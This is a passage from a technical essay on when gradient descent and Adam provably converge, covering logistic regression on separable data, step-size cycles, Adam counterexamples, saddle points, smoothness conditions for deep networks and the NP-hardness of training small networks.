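$$e^{w_{t+1}}\approx e^{w_t}\left(1+\eta\,e^{-w_t}\right)=e^{w_t}+\eta$$

So $e^{w_t}$ grows by about $\eta$ at each step. After $t$ steps it is about $\eta t$, which makes $w_t$ about $\log t+\log\eta$ and the loss about $1/(\eta t)$. With a step size of 1, the weight is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million.

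The endless growth never changes which patients the model classifies as diabetic, but it changes the probabilities, so they depend on when the developer stopped training. For a new patient with $x=0.5$, the model gives a 97% probability of diabetes after a thousand steps and 99.9% after a million.

With several features, the question is which direction the weights take on their way to infinity, because the direction fixes the boundary between the two classes. Soudry and colleagues answered it for every dataset that some linear rule separates perfectly. If the labels $y_i$ are $1$ and $-1$, then GD with a fixed step size below the smoothness limit produces weights of the form

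$$w_t=\hat w\log t+\rho_t$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that satisfies $y_i\,\hat w\cdot x_i\ge1$ for every training example. This vector gives the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the training examples closest to it. The remainder $\rho_t$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ on the rest. The direction of the weights therefore converges to that of $\hat w$ from any starting point.

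Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident about it. Late in training, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary, so these examples determine the direction of the weights.

GD converges to this direction very slowly. Take two examples with label 1, at $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The shortest vector that meets the conditions is $\hat w=(1,0.5)$, so the second weight should end up half as large as the first. If GD starts from zero with a step size of 2, the derivation above gives a first weight of about $\log t$ and a second of about $\tfrac12\log 4t$. Their ratio is therefore about $0.5+0.69/\log t$, which is 0.60 after a thousand steps and still 0.55 after a million. Halving the ratio's error requires squaring the number of steps. This agrees with the general rate of order $1/\log t$ that Soudry and colleagues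 proved. The loss falls faster, at a rate of order $1/t$, so a developer who watches only the loss would think training had finished long before the boundary stopped moving.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, sped this up for the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss. They took larger steps as the gradient shrank, which improved the rate for the margin to order $\log t/\sqrt t$. They also showed that GD need not reach the maximum margin if the loss falls off more slowly, like a power of the margin. Soudry and colleagues add that changing the optimiser, for example to Adam, changes the bias too. So even the limiting direction depends on the loss and the algorithm as well as the linear model.

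### Step sizes that are too large

On separable data, the direction of the weights converges with any constant step size. When no linear rule classifies every example correctly, logistic regression has a finite minimiser, which is unique if the inputs span the whole space. GD can fail to converge here if the step size is large, even though this case seems easier.

The usual step-size limit is $2/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature of the loss anywhere. GD that starts close to the minimiser converges with any step size below $2/h$, where $h$ is the largest curvature at the minimiser. The logistic loss is most curved at $w=0$, so $2/h$ can be far higher than $2/\beta$. For a dataset with 99 copies of the example $x=1$ and one copy with the opposite label, $2/\beta$ is 8 and $2/h$ is about 202. Larger steps often make training faster, so it would be useful if GD also converged from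 distant starting points with every step size below $2/h$.

*Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is false. With a single feature, GD converges from every starting point if the step size is at most $1/h$, but for any $c$ above 1 and up to 2, there is a dataset on which GD with step size $c/h$ can settle into a cycle. With two or more features, there is such a dataset for any $c$ above 0 and up to 2.

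One of their datasets has a single feature and the label 1 throughout. It contains 250 copies of $x=1$, 200 copies of $x=-1$ and 15 outliers at $x=70$. The minimiser is at about 0.22. With a step size of $1.5/h$, which is about 6.3 here, GD can fall into a cycle of seven weights, approximately

$$14.5\to11.8\to9.1\to6.4\to3.8\to1.2\to-0.1\to14.5$$

While the weight is well above zero, the model classifies the outliers correctly with high confidence, so they have almost no effect on the gradient. The other examples move the weight down towards the minimiser in long steps, and the last of these overshoots to just below zero. The model then misclassifies all 15 outliers, and their huge gradient sends the weight back to 14.5. Without the outliers, GD converges from the same starting point. With them, it still converges if it starts close enough to 0.22, so convergence depends on the starting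 point even though the loss is convex and has only one minimiser.

The standard theorem still holds, because the outliers raise the curvature near zero so much that $2/\beta$ for this dataset is only about 0.05. The practical risk below $2/h$ is unclear. Meng and colleagues ran GD from 1,024 random starting points on each of two real datasets and saw no clear cycles below that limit, but the features in both datasets lay between −1 and 1, which ruled out outliers of this kind. Even if $2/h$ were a safe limit, it would be awkward to use, because calculating $h$ requires first finding the minimiser.

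A July 2025 follow-up, *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (Meng, Goujaud and colleagues, 2025), tested whether outliers were the whole problem by requiring every input vector to have the same length. Developers often impose this condition on text data so that long documents don't outweigh short ones. The paper proves that with one feature, GD then converges from every starting point with any step size below $2/h$. With more features, GD can still fail to converge. When Meng and colleagues spread one of the earlier two-feature counterexamples over a sphere in 5,000 dimensions, GD still fell into a cycle of 13 steps. They also found counterexamples with only two features. In all of these datasets, the inputs are spread very unevenly over the sphere. If the inputs are spread uniformly and GD minimises the average loss over the whole distribution rather than a finite sample, it converges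 with any step size below $2/h$.

### Adam on a convex problem

Neural networks are usually trained with Adam or one of its variants, and developers can use the same optimisers for linear models. Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square, and updates each parameter separately:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t$$

$$v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

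Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives larger steps to parameters whose gradients have recently been small. In practice, developers add a tiny constant to $\sqrt{v_t}$ to avoid dividing by zero. $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, typically 0.9 and 0.999, control how long past gradients influence the averages and are unrelated to the smoothness constant $\beta$.

Adam's inventors, Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, published a proof that it converges on convex problems. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found a mistake in the proof. It assumes that the effective step size $\eta_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ never increases, but the step size increases whenever a large gradient's contribution to $v_t$ decays quickly enough. They also built a convex problem on which Adam converges to the worst possible point.

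The problem has one parameter $w$, restricted to between −1 and 1. The loss at each step is linear in $w$, and its slope cycles through $C,-1,-1$ for some $C$ above 2. The average slope is positive, so the best value is $w=-1$. Reddi and colleagues set $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=1/(1+C^2)$. For $C=3$, $\beta_2$ is 0.1 and $v_t$ soon settles into a repeating pattern. The table shows how far Adam and SGD move $w$ at each step, in multiples of the step size and ignoring the limits on $w$.

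| Slope | $\sqrt{v_t}$ | Adam's move | SGD's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −3 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +1 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Total | | +0.68 | −1 |

SGD correctly moves towards −1. Adam divides the slope of 3 by almost 3, so the step from this one informative gradient is about as large as the step from either of the others, and the two small slopes together outweigh it. Adam drifts up to $w=1$ and stays near it, even though the step size shrinks to zero in the way that normally guarantees convergence.

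Adam can fail even when $\beta_2$ is much larger than 0.1, as it is in practice. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ with $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, which includes the usual settings, Adam fails on some convex problem of this kind. In an experiment with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, they drew a slope of 1010 with probability 0.01 and a slope of −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the wrong end.

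*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) removed the remaining restriction by proving that slopes of $2+\delta,-1,-1$ make Adam fail for every choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, if $\delta$ is small enough for the chosen values. The same pattern makes several relatives of Adam fail, including AdamW and Muon. Adam ends at the worst point, but the damage may be slight, because its average loss there exceeds the best possible by only $2\delta/3$.

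Reddi and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, AMSGrad, divides by the largest $v_t$ so far, so the effective step size can never grow. The second lets $\beta_2$ rise towards 1 during training, so that old gradients lose their influence on $v_t$ more and more slowly. They proved that both bring the average loss down to the best possible on convex problems with bounded gradients, under conditions on how $\beta_1$ and the step size change. According to Heilman and Mohanty, a later proof for AMSGrad allows $\beta_1$ to stay constant, but Adam still seems to be more widely used.

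Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, defend the original algorithm. They point out that Reddi and colleagues choose $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas developers usually start with a problem and tune the settings to suit it. For a given class of smooth problems, they prove that Adam converges if $\beta_2$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the class and $\beta_1$ is below $\sqrt{\beta_2}$. In general, though, it converges only to the neighbourhood of points where the gradient is zero. It converges to the points themselves if the gradients of all the batches are zero there.

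This explains well why Adam usually works, but it doesn't restore Lipton's guarantee for a developer who fixes $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ once and then retrains on whatever data arrive, because that developer, like Reddi and colleagues, chooses the settings before the problem. A developer who can bound the relevant properties of all future datasets could set $\beta_2$ high enough in advance, much as one chooses a safe step size for GD, but would still get only the weaker kind of convergence.

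Constant step sizes cause a separate failure. In *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods*, Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen (2024) proved that if the step sizes do not shrink to zero and the batch sizes stay bounded, Adam does not converge to any point, even on noisy problems as simple as the temperature forecaster. Suitably shrinking the steps fixes this failure in plain SGD but may not fix it in Adam. In *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025), Dereich, Do and colleagues studied strongly convex quadratic problems with shrinking steps and proved that Adam converges to the true minimiser only if the data are distributed symmetrically. The forecaster's training days of −6, 4 and 14 degrees are symmetric about their average of 4. Days of 0, 0 and 12 degrees have the same average but are not symmetric, so Adam's forecast would settle at a value other than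 4. The error is at most a constant times $(1-\beta_2)$ divided by the batch size, so it is likely to be small with the usual settings and large batches.

### What a small ridge penalty repairs

A ridge penalty restores a unique solution for both the duplicated thermometers and the separable patients. For the thermometers, rescaled so that $c=1$, the penalised loss is

$$(a+b-1)^2+\lambda(a^2+b^2)$$

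Its only minimiser is $a=b=1/(2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, both weights end at about 0.498 from every starting point, including $(1,-1)$. With a step size of one over the largest curvature, GD corrects the sum of the weights in a single step, but because the penalty is small, it needs about 920 steps to shrink their difference to a hundredth of its initial value. A developer who ends training once the predictions on the training data stop changing would still have a model that depends on its starting weights.

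For the two patients, the weight settles at about 2.8 with $\lambda=0.01$ and at about 4.7 with $\lambda=0.001$. The new patient with $x=0.5$ then has an 80% or a 91% probability of diabetes, however long training continues. The model's confidence is still partly arbitrary, but it now depends on a number the developer chose and can report. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the solutions approach those that GD tends towards without a penalty. In linear regression the weights approach the minimum-norm solution, and in logistic regression on separable data their direction approaches the maximum-margin one.

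Even with the penalty, training can fail to converge if the step size is too large, and Adam can miss the minimiser even when the loss is strongly convex. A guarantee of convergence to a unique solution therefore depends on the model, loss, penalty, data condition, algorithm and step size together. If two hospitals both use logistic regression, the theorem might cover only the one that kept the penalty.

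## Non-convex losses and convergence to a stationary point

For a convex loss, a zero gradient means that training has found a global minimiser. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Mathematicians can still prove that gradient descent reaches points where the gradient is nearly zero, but until 2026 the proofs relied on assumptions that most networks don't satisfy.

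### Swapping two hidden units

Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x)=a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$$

ReLU, a common choice for the nonlinear function between layers, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With $w=(1,-1)$ and $a=(1,-1)$, the first unit is nonzero only for positive inputs, the second only for negative ones, and the network computes $f(x)=x$. Its mean squared loss on the training points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ is zero.

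Swapping the two units gives $w=(-1,1)$ and $a=(-1,1)$. The network still computes $f(x)=x$, so this is a second perfect solution. Halfway between the two solutions, all four parameters are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input and the loss is 1. A convex loss would be zero there, so this loss is not convex.

On the straight line between the solutions, the parameters are $w=a=(s,-s)$, with $s$ running from 1 to −1. The network computes $s^2x$, and its loss is $(s^2-1)^2$. This loss has the same shape as that of the forecaster that predicts $w^2$ degrees, with two valleys and a hump between them.

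Larger networks have the same problem. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. Averaging the original and swapped weights makes the two units identical, so they act as one. A convex loss would be no higher at this average than at the two original settings, so the loss can't be convex if reaching its minimum requires two different units.

### Minima, saddle points and flat regions

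The midpoint in this example is a stationary point. Moving from it towards either solution lowers the loss, but moving to $w=(s,-s)$ and $a=(-s,s)$ makes the network compute $-s^2x$ and raises the loss to $(1+s^2)^2$. A stationary point is a saddle point if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If GD starts with all the weights at zero, it stays at this saddle point.

At a local minimum, no nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss, although a distant one may. With $w=(1,1)$ and $a=(0.5,0.5)$, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Its output is correct at $x=1$ but is 0 at $x=-1$, so its loss is 0.5. Both units are inactive at $x=-1$ and stay inactive after any small change to the weights, so no small change can correct that prediction. GD with small steps from $w=(1,1)$ and $a=(0,0)$ ends at a local minimum of this kind.

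The loss can also be flat over a whole region. Suppose each hidden unit subtracts 5 before applying ReLU. With $w=(1,-1)$, both units are inactive on both training points, and they stay inactive for all nearby weights. The loss is 1 throughout this region and the gradient is zero, so GD can't move, even though $w=(6,-6)$ and $a=(1,-1)$ would fit both points exactly.

### The descent lemma

GD makes progress on a non-convex loss if the loss is smooth. The reason is the descent lemma, which is the bound that places the graph below a bowl of curvature $\beta$. For a move from $u$ to $u+d$, the change in the loss is the slope added up along the way:

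$$L(u+d)-L(u)=\int_0^1\nabla L(u+sd)\cdot d\;ds$$

By smoothness, the gradient at $u+sd$ differs from the gradient at $u$ by at most $\beta s\|d\|$. Replacing the first by the second therefore adds an error of at most $\beta s\|d\|^2$ at each point, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives

$$L(u+d)\le L(u)+\nabla L(u)\cdot d+\frac{\beta}{2}\|d\|^2$$

A GD step is $d=-\eta\nabla L(w_t)$. If $\eta$ is at most $1/\beta$, the lemma gives

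$$L(w_{t+1})\le L(w_t)-\eta\left(1-\frac{\beta\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2\le L(w_t)-\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2$$

So a steep gradient forces a large drop in the loss. The usual losses can't fall below zero, which limits how many large drops there can be. Adding up the inequality over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2\le L(w_0)$$

The smallest of the $T$ squared gradients is no larger than their average, so

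$$\min_{t<T}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2\le\frac{2L(w_0)}{\eta T}$$

For example, if the initial loss is 1 and $\beta=10$, a step size of 0.1 guarantees a squared gradient norm of at most 0.01 within 2,000 steps.

This proof does not use convexity, but it shows only that the gradient tends to zero, not that the weights converge to a solution. The weights may keep growing forever, as they do in logistic regression on separable data.

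The bound also gives no information about the final loss. The gradient tends to zero even in a run that stays at the saddle point, where the loss is 1, or ends at the local minimum described above, where the loss is 0.5.

A small gradient can also occur long before training has finished. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, found this in a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A different random rule generated each training sequence, setting each symbol's probabilities based on the few symbols before it. In the experiment they illustrate, the rule used the previous three symbols, so the network had to find earlier occurrences of the last three symbols and count what followed them.

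It learned this in stages. The test loss fell, stayed almost level, then fell again. During the level stretches, the loss matched that of simpler methods, such as counting how often each symbol appears or looking only at the last symbol. Varre and colleagues constructed parameter settings that carry out these methods and proved that the gradient there approaches zero as the sequences and the weights grow without limit. A developer who stopped training as soon as the gradient looked small could end up with a model that uses one of these simpler methods.

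### Avoiding saddle points

GD started at random will almost never get stuck at the saddle point of the two-unit network, because it would have to start exactly on a path that leads there. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved a general theorem of this kind for strict saddle points in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*. A saddle point is strict if the surface curves downwards in at least one direction, so that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

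They illustrate the idea with the loss

$$L(a,b)=\frac{1}{2}a^2+\frac{1}{4}b^4-\frac{1}{2}b^2$$

This function has minima at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and a strict saddle point at $(0,0)$. GD multiplies $a$ by $1-\eta$ at each step, while a small $b$ grows by a factor of about $1+\eta$. With a small step size, GD therefore converges to the saddle point only if $b$ starts at exactly zero. These starting points form a line, and a starting point drawn at random from the plane has zero probability of landing on it.

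In general, the points near a strict saddle from which GD converges to the saddle lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the parameter space, so they have zero volume. GD could still reach this surface from far away, but Lee and colleagues show that a GD step is reversible if the step size is below $1/\beta$. Tracing the surface backwards through any number of steps then produces only sets of zero volume, so the distant starting points that lead to the surface have zero volume too.

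The theorem requires a loss with continuous second derivatives, a gradient that is $\beta$-Lipschitz everywhere, a step size below $1/\beta$, and a starting point drawn from a probability density. To conclude that GD converges to a local minimum, we also need every saddle point to be strict, the set of saddle points to be countable, and GD to converge to some point.

Several of these conditions are problematic for networks. In the two-unit network, multiplying $w_1$ and dividing $a_1$ by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged. Stationary points therefore often form continuous curves, which contain uncountably many points. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, extended the theorem to this case. *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers* (2017) explains that they also replaced smoothness everywhere with smoothness on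 a convex region that GD never leaves.

The rescaling also creates a problem for convergence. Lee and colleagues give a sufficient condition for convergence that requires the loss to go to infinity as the weights do, and they say that most machine-learning losses meet this requirement. The two-unit network's loss doesn't, because we can make $w_1$ as large as we like without changing the loss, by shrinking $a_1$ to compensate. Adding a penalty on the weights would fix this.

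Strictness can fail as soon as a network has three layers. If each layer has a single weight and no nonlinear function, the network computes $w_1w_2w_3x$, and its loss on the two training points is $(w_1w_2w_3-1)^2$. The point with all weights zero is a saddle, but every second derivative is zero there, so it is not strict. GD can get stuck at such points. On the loss $w^3$, for example, GD with a small step size from a small positive $w$ approaches zero and never gets past it, although the loss keeps falling for negative $w$. The bad starting points now fill an interval, so a random start can easily land among them.

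Even when every condition holds, escape can be slow. In the example with $a$ and $b$, a step size of 0.1 makes a small $b$ grow by about 10% per step, so starting a thousand times closer to the bad line adds about 72 steps. The survey *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) cautions that almost-sure convergence does not imply fast convergence. GD may also end up at a poor local minimum.

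### Why network losses are not smooth

Both the descent lemma and the saddle-point theorem assume a smooth loss, but the losses of most networks are not smooth over the whole parameter space. Take a network with $D$ layers and one weight per layer, again without nonlinear functions, and the loss

$$L(w)=(w_1w_2\cdots w_D-1)^2$$

The curvature along $w_1$ is $2(w_2\cdots w_D)^2$. If the other weights all equal $r$, this is $2r^{2D-2}$, which has no upper limit. With four layers, doubling $r$ multiplies the curvature by 64.

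So no constant step size makes GD converge from every starting point. With two layers and a step size of 0.1, GD converges if both weights start at 0.5. If both start at 5, the first step takes them to −19, the second to 1,349, and training diverges.

One way around this is to prove that the weights stay in a bounded region, where the curvature has a limit. Most such proofs assume a network so wide that the weights hardly move. Other researchers have assumed weaker forms of smoothness, for instance by letting the curvature grow with the gradient. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, object that these conditions provably hold only for special networks, such as a two-layer network with one layer frozen.

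### A guarantee for any width, depth and dataset

Mu and Klabjan derived a smoothness condition that the losses of ordinary feedforward networks satisfy. A feedforward network passes its input through one layer after another, as the two-unit network does. Their theorem holds for any width, any depth of at least two layers, any initial weights and any dataset.

The theorem requires activation functions (the nonlinear functions between layers) whose slopes are bounded and don't change abruptly. Tanh, sigmoid, softplus and GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, meet this requirement. The penalty for error must also be smooth as a function of the network's output, which is true of squared error and the logistic loss. The algorithm is GD on the full training set.

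They prove that for a network with $D$ layers, the gradient changes by at most the distance moved times a polynomial of degree $2D-2$ in the sizes of the weights at the two endpoints, with a further factor that depends on the current loss. This is the same power as in the one-weight-per-layer example. They then integrate along the line between the endpoints, as in the descent lemma, and arrive at a bound that needs only the current weights and loss, along with the size of the move. This leads to the step size

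$$\eta_t=\frac{1}{\rho\left(1+\sqrt{L(w_t)}\right)\left(1+\|w_t\|+\|w_t\|^2+\cdots+\|w_t\|^{2D-2}\right)}$$

The constant $\rho$ depends on the depth, the width, the largest input value, the activation functions and the type of loss. A developer can calculate every term before taking the step. Each step then lowers the loss by at least $\eta_t\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2/(2D)$. Adding up as before, and writing $S_T$ for the sum of the first $T$ step sizes, we get

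$$\min_{t<T}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2\le\frac{2D\,L(w_0)}{S_T}$$

This is useful only if $S_T$ grows without limit. The danger is that the weights grow so quickly that the step sizes shrink too fast and training stalls. Mu and Klabjan rule this out with an induction, but a shorter argument gives the same rate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total distance that GD travels is at most

$$\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\|\nabla L(w_t)\|\le\sqrt{S_T}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2}\le\sqrt{2D\,L(w_0)\,S_T}$$

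The size of the weights therefore grows no faster than $\sqrt{S_T}$, and its power $2D-2$ no faster than $S_T^{D-1}$. Each new step size is then at least a constant divided by $S_T^{D-1}$, up to lower-order terms. A sum that grows by $1/S^{D-1}$ per step has a $D$th power that grows by roughly a constant per step, so $S_T$ grows at least like $T^{1/D}$. The smallest squared gradient therefore falls at least as fast as

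$$\frac{1}{T^{1/D}}$$

To cut this bound tenfold, we need $10^D$ times as many steps. That is 100 times as many for two layers, 10,000 for four and 100 million for eight, compared with ten times as many for a smooth loss. If the weights stay within a known distance of zero, Mu and Klabjan recover the faster rate of $1/T$ with a constant step size. They don't know whether the slower rate is the true worst case or a product of their proof.

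The constants are also too large to be practical. For a four-layer tanh network with one output, trained with the logistic loss on images of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, $\rho$ is about 6.4 billion if no hidden layer is wider than the input. The prescribed step size is then below $1.6\times10^{-10}$, however small the weights are, so training would make almost no progress in a realistic amount of time.

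This is still an a priori guarantee in Lipton's sense, because the step-size rule and the rate are known before the data arrive. But it covers much less than he claimed for linear models. It shows that GD reaches points where the gradient is as small as we like, but not that the weights converge, the loss is low or another run would end in the same place.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Mu and Klabjan tested their step-size rule on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. They used GELU networks with hidden layers of 512 units, and replaced the constants in the rule with a single tunable number. The step size started large and shrank during training. The loss fell faster and more steadily than with constant step sizes of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1.

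Another experiment tested whether depth itself slows training. Adding layers normally adds parameters, which could also affect the speed, so the layers of each network reused roughly the same weights to keep the number of parameters fixed. Each network trained for 100 passes through the data. The deeper networks generally learned more slowly, with both constant and shrinking step sizes. The eight-layer network was the slowest, although its step size was larger than the others' for much of the run.

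The two-layer network was an exception. Its loss dropped quickly, then levelled off above the losses of all the deeper networks. When Mu and Klabjan extended its training to 1,000 passes, the loss still seemed to have settled, but the weights kept growing. They suggest that the network was approaching a stationary point at infinity. If so, it is a practical example of training that approaches a stationary point at a higher loss than other networks reach.

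They take the slower training of deeper networks as evidence that the dependence on depth is real. That seems plausible for networks with shared weights, but slower training doesn't establish the exponent $1/D$, and ordinary networks might behave differently. The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments, which used random batches of 512 images and step sizes far larger than it allows.

The theorem also excludes ReLU. When the input to a ReLU unit crosses zero, its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient can change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance. Mu and Klabjan say this leaves the behaviour of GD on ReLU networks largely unexplained. Their theorem would cover the two-unit network only if we replaced ReLU with a smoother function.

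### SGD on deep linear networks

Random batches make it harder to keep the weights bounded, because a step that lowers the loss on one batch can raise it on the rest of the data. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn with no nonlinear function between them. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their loss is non-convex because it depends on the product of the matrices.

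They add the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2\right)^{p}$$

to the squared error, where $p$ is at least the number of layers. With $p=1$ this would be an ordinary ridge penalty. A three-layer network needs at least the sixth power of the weights' size, because its squared error can itself grow like the sixth power. For large weights, the penalty then pulls them back more strongly than any batch can push them out. If $p$ exactly equals the number of layers, $\lambda$ must also exceed a threshold that depends on the data, so a developer who wants to fix the penalty in advance should choose a larger $p$.

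If the step sizes are small enough and satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, then with probability one the penalised loss converges, its gradient tends to zero, and the weights approach the set of stationary points. This is stronger than a bound on the smallest gradient visited, because it means the gradient eventually stays small. But the theorem gives no convergence rate, and the weights could in principle keep drifting along a connected set of stationary points.

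The proof needs the penalty because SGD uses random batches. For full-batch GD on deep linear networks without a penalty, *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) had already proved convergence from a suitable set of starting points, almost none of which lead to a strict saddle point. Nguegnang and colleagues report that the corresponding problem for SGD is still open because nobody has shown that the weights stay bounded.

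Their experiments used 300 randomly generated examples and networks of three and four layers. The loss converged and the weights stayed bounded, as the theorem guarantees. For the three-layer network, the fixed schedule they calculated from the theorem allows a first step size of only about 0.00003. In another test, they started with a step size of 0.9, let the step sizes shrink too slowly to meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, and used a weaker penalty than the theorem requires. The weights still stayed bounded, so the conditions are probably much stricter than necessary.

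### Transformers and adaptive optimisers

Transformers are harder to analyse than feedforward networks because of attention, which lets each position in a text draw on other positions in proportions that the network computes from the text. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, covers transformers with many layers and several other architectures, and shows that for almost every starting point, GD with a suitable constant step size converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point.

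The main obstacle to using this result is that, according to Mu and Klabjan, the network must be wider than the number of training examples multiplied by the dimension of the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so a network would need more than 150 million units in one layer. Mu and Klabjan add that Wang's step size depends on quantities a developer can't know before training, such as the location of the stationary point. However, Wang shows that the permitted step size depends on the depth and the narrower layers rather than on the widest layer, so width restricts the step size less than in earlier theories.

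Other results avoid this condition by studying much smaller transformers. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves that GD converges exponentially fast on a single-layer transformer if its initial weights are suitable. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) covers transformers with several attention heads and proves a bound that doesn't get worse as the text gets longer. But this bound applies only while the weights stay close to their initial values, and in practice they may move far from them.

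All of these results concern plain GD rather than Adam. The convergence theorem for unmodified Adam by Zhang and colleagues assumes a smooth loss, so it doesn't apply to networks in general. In *Convergence Rates for the RMSprop Optimizer with Full Control of the Hyperparameters*, Dereich and Jentzen (2026) studied RMSprop, which is essentially Adam without the running average of the gradient. They bound the expected gap between the loss and its minimum by three terms. The first shrinks exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, and the second is proportional to the current step size. The third is proportional to $(1-\beta_2)^2$, with $\beta_2$ as in Adam, and does not shrink during training. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.99$, this factor is 0.0001, but the constant multiplying it grows with the number of parameters.

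Dereich and Jentzen's bound avoids a practical weakness of some earlier ones. Developers typically add $10^{-8}$ to avoid dividing by zero, so an error bound that grows with the inverse square of the added number contains a factor of $10^{16}$ and is useless. The constants in Dereich and Jentzen's bound stay bounded even when the added number is zero.

However, they too assume a smooth loss. They also assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which says that the loss exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times the squared gradient norm. They assume this only within some region, and their bound holds only until training leaves it. The inequality rules out saddle points and poor local minima by assumption. The two-unit network violates it when all the weights are zero, because the gradient is zero but the loss is 1.

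## Whether training a network reaches a global minimum

A network can converge to a stationary point without reaching a global minimum, the lowest loss available to it. Probably no algorithm can find a global minimum quickly for every network and dataset. Researchers have proved that training reaches one in special cases, mostly for networks with far more hidden units than training examples.

### Training a three-unit network

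In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights lets a network with two hidden units and one output unit classify every training example correctly. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The network's inputs are zeros and ones, and every training example has a yes-or-no label.

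A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. A fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two teams so that no group of friends is entirely on one team. Each training example has one input per pupil. The example with all inputs 0 is labeled "yes". Each pupil gets an example, labeled "no", with a 1 for that pupil and 0 for everyone else. Each group of friends gets an example, labeled "yes", with a 1 for every member and 0 for everyone else.

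Each hidden unit divides the space of inputs with a plane. Suppose the network answers "yes" only on the side of both planes where the all-zero example lies. At least one plane must then cut off each pupil's "no" example, and the teacher can assign the pupil to a team according to which plane does so. No plane can cut off all the members of a group of friends. Each member's weight alone would then take the sum past the threshold, so their combined weights would too, and the plane would also cut off the group's "yes" example. A network that fits the data therefore gives the teacher a valid division. Conversely, every valid division gives suitable planes. Blum and Rivest add six examples to rule out other ways of combining the two hidden units.

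This result applies to every training algorithm. Gradient descent could not train this network in any case, because a threshold unit's output has zero slope almost everywhere. Blum and Rivest also cite earlier work by J. Stephen Judd showing that the problem remains NP-complete for a broader class of networks even if the network only has to classify two-thirds of the examples correctly.

Using a different network can make the same data easy to fit. In one variant, the output unit outputs 1 when exactly one of the hidden units does. Training this network is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But its output depends only on the sign of the product of two weighted sums, which expands into a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. A linear classifier with these products as extra features can therefore classify any dataset that the network can, and linear programming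 finds its weights quickly.

### Exact training with ReLU units

Later proofs placed the exact training of networks in a class of problems, called ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals), that is probably harder still. The central problem in this class is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that deciding whether a network can bring its training loss below a given threshold is as hard as any problem in the class. Their proof relies on networks with contrived connections that developers would have no reason to build.

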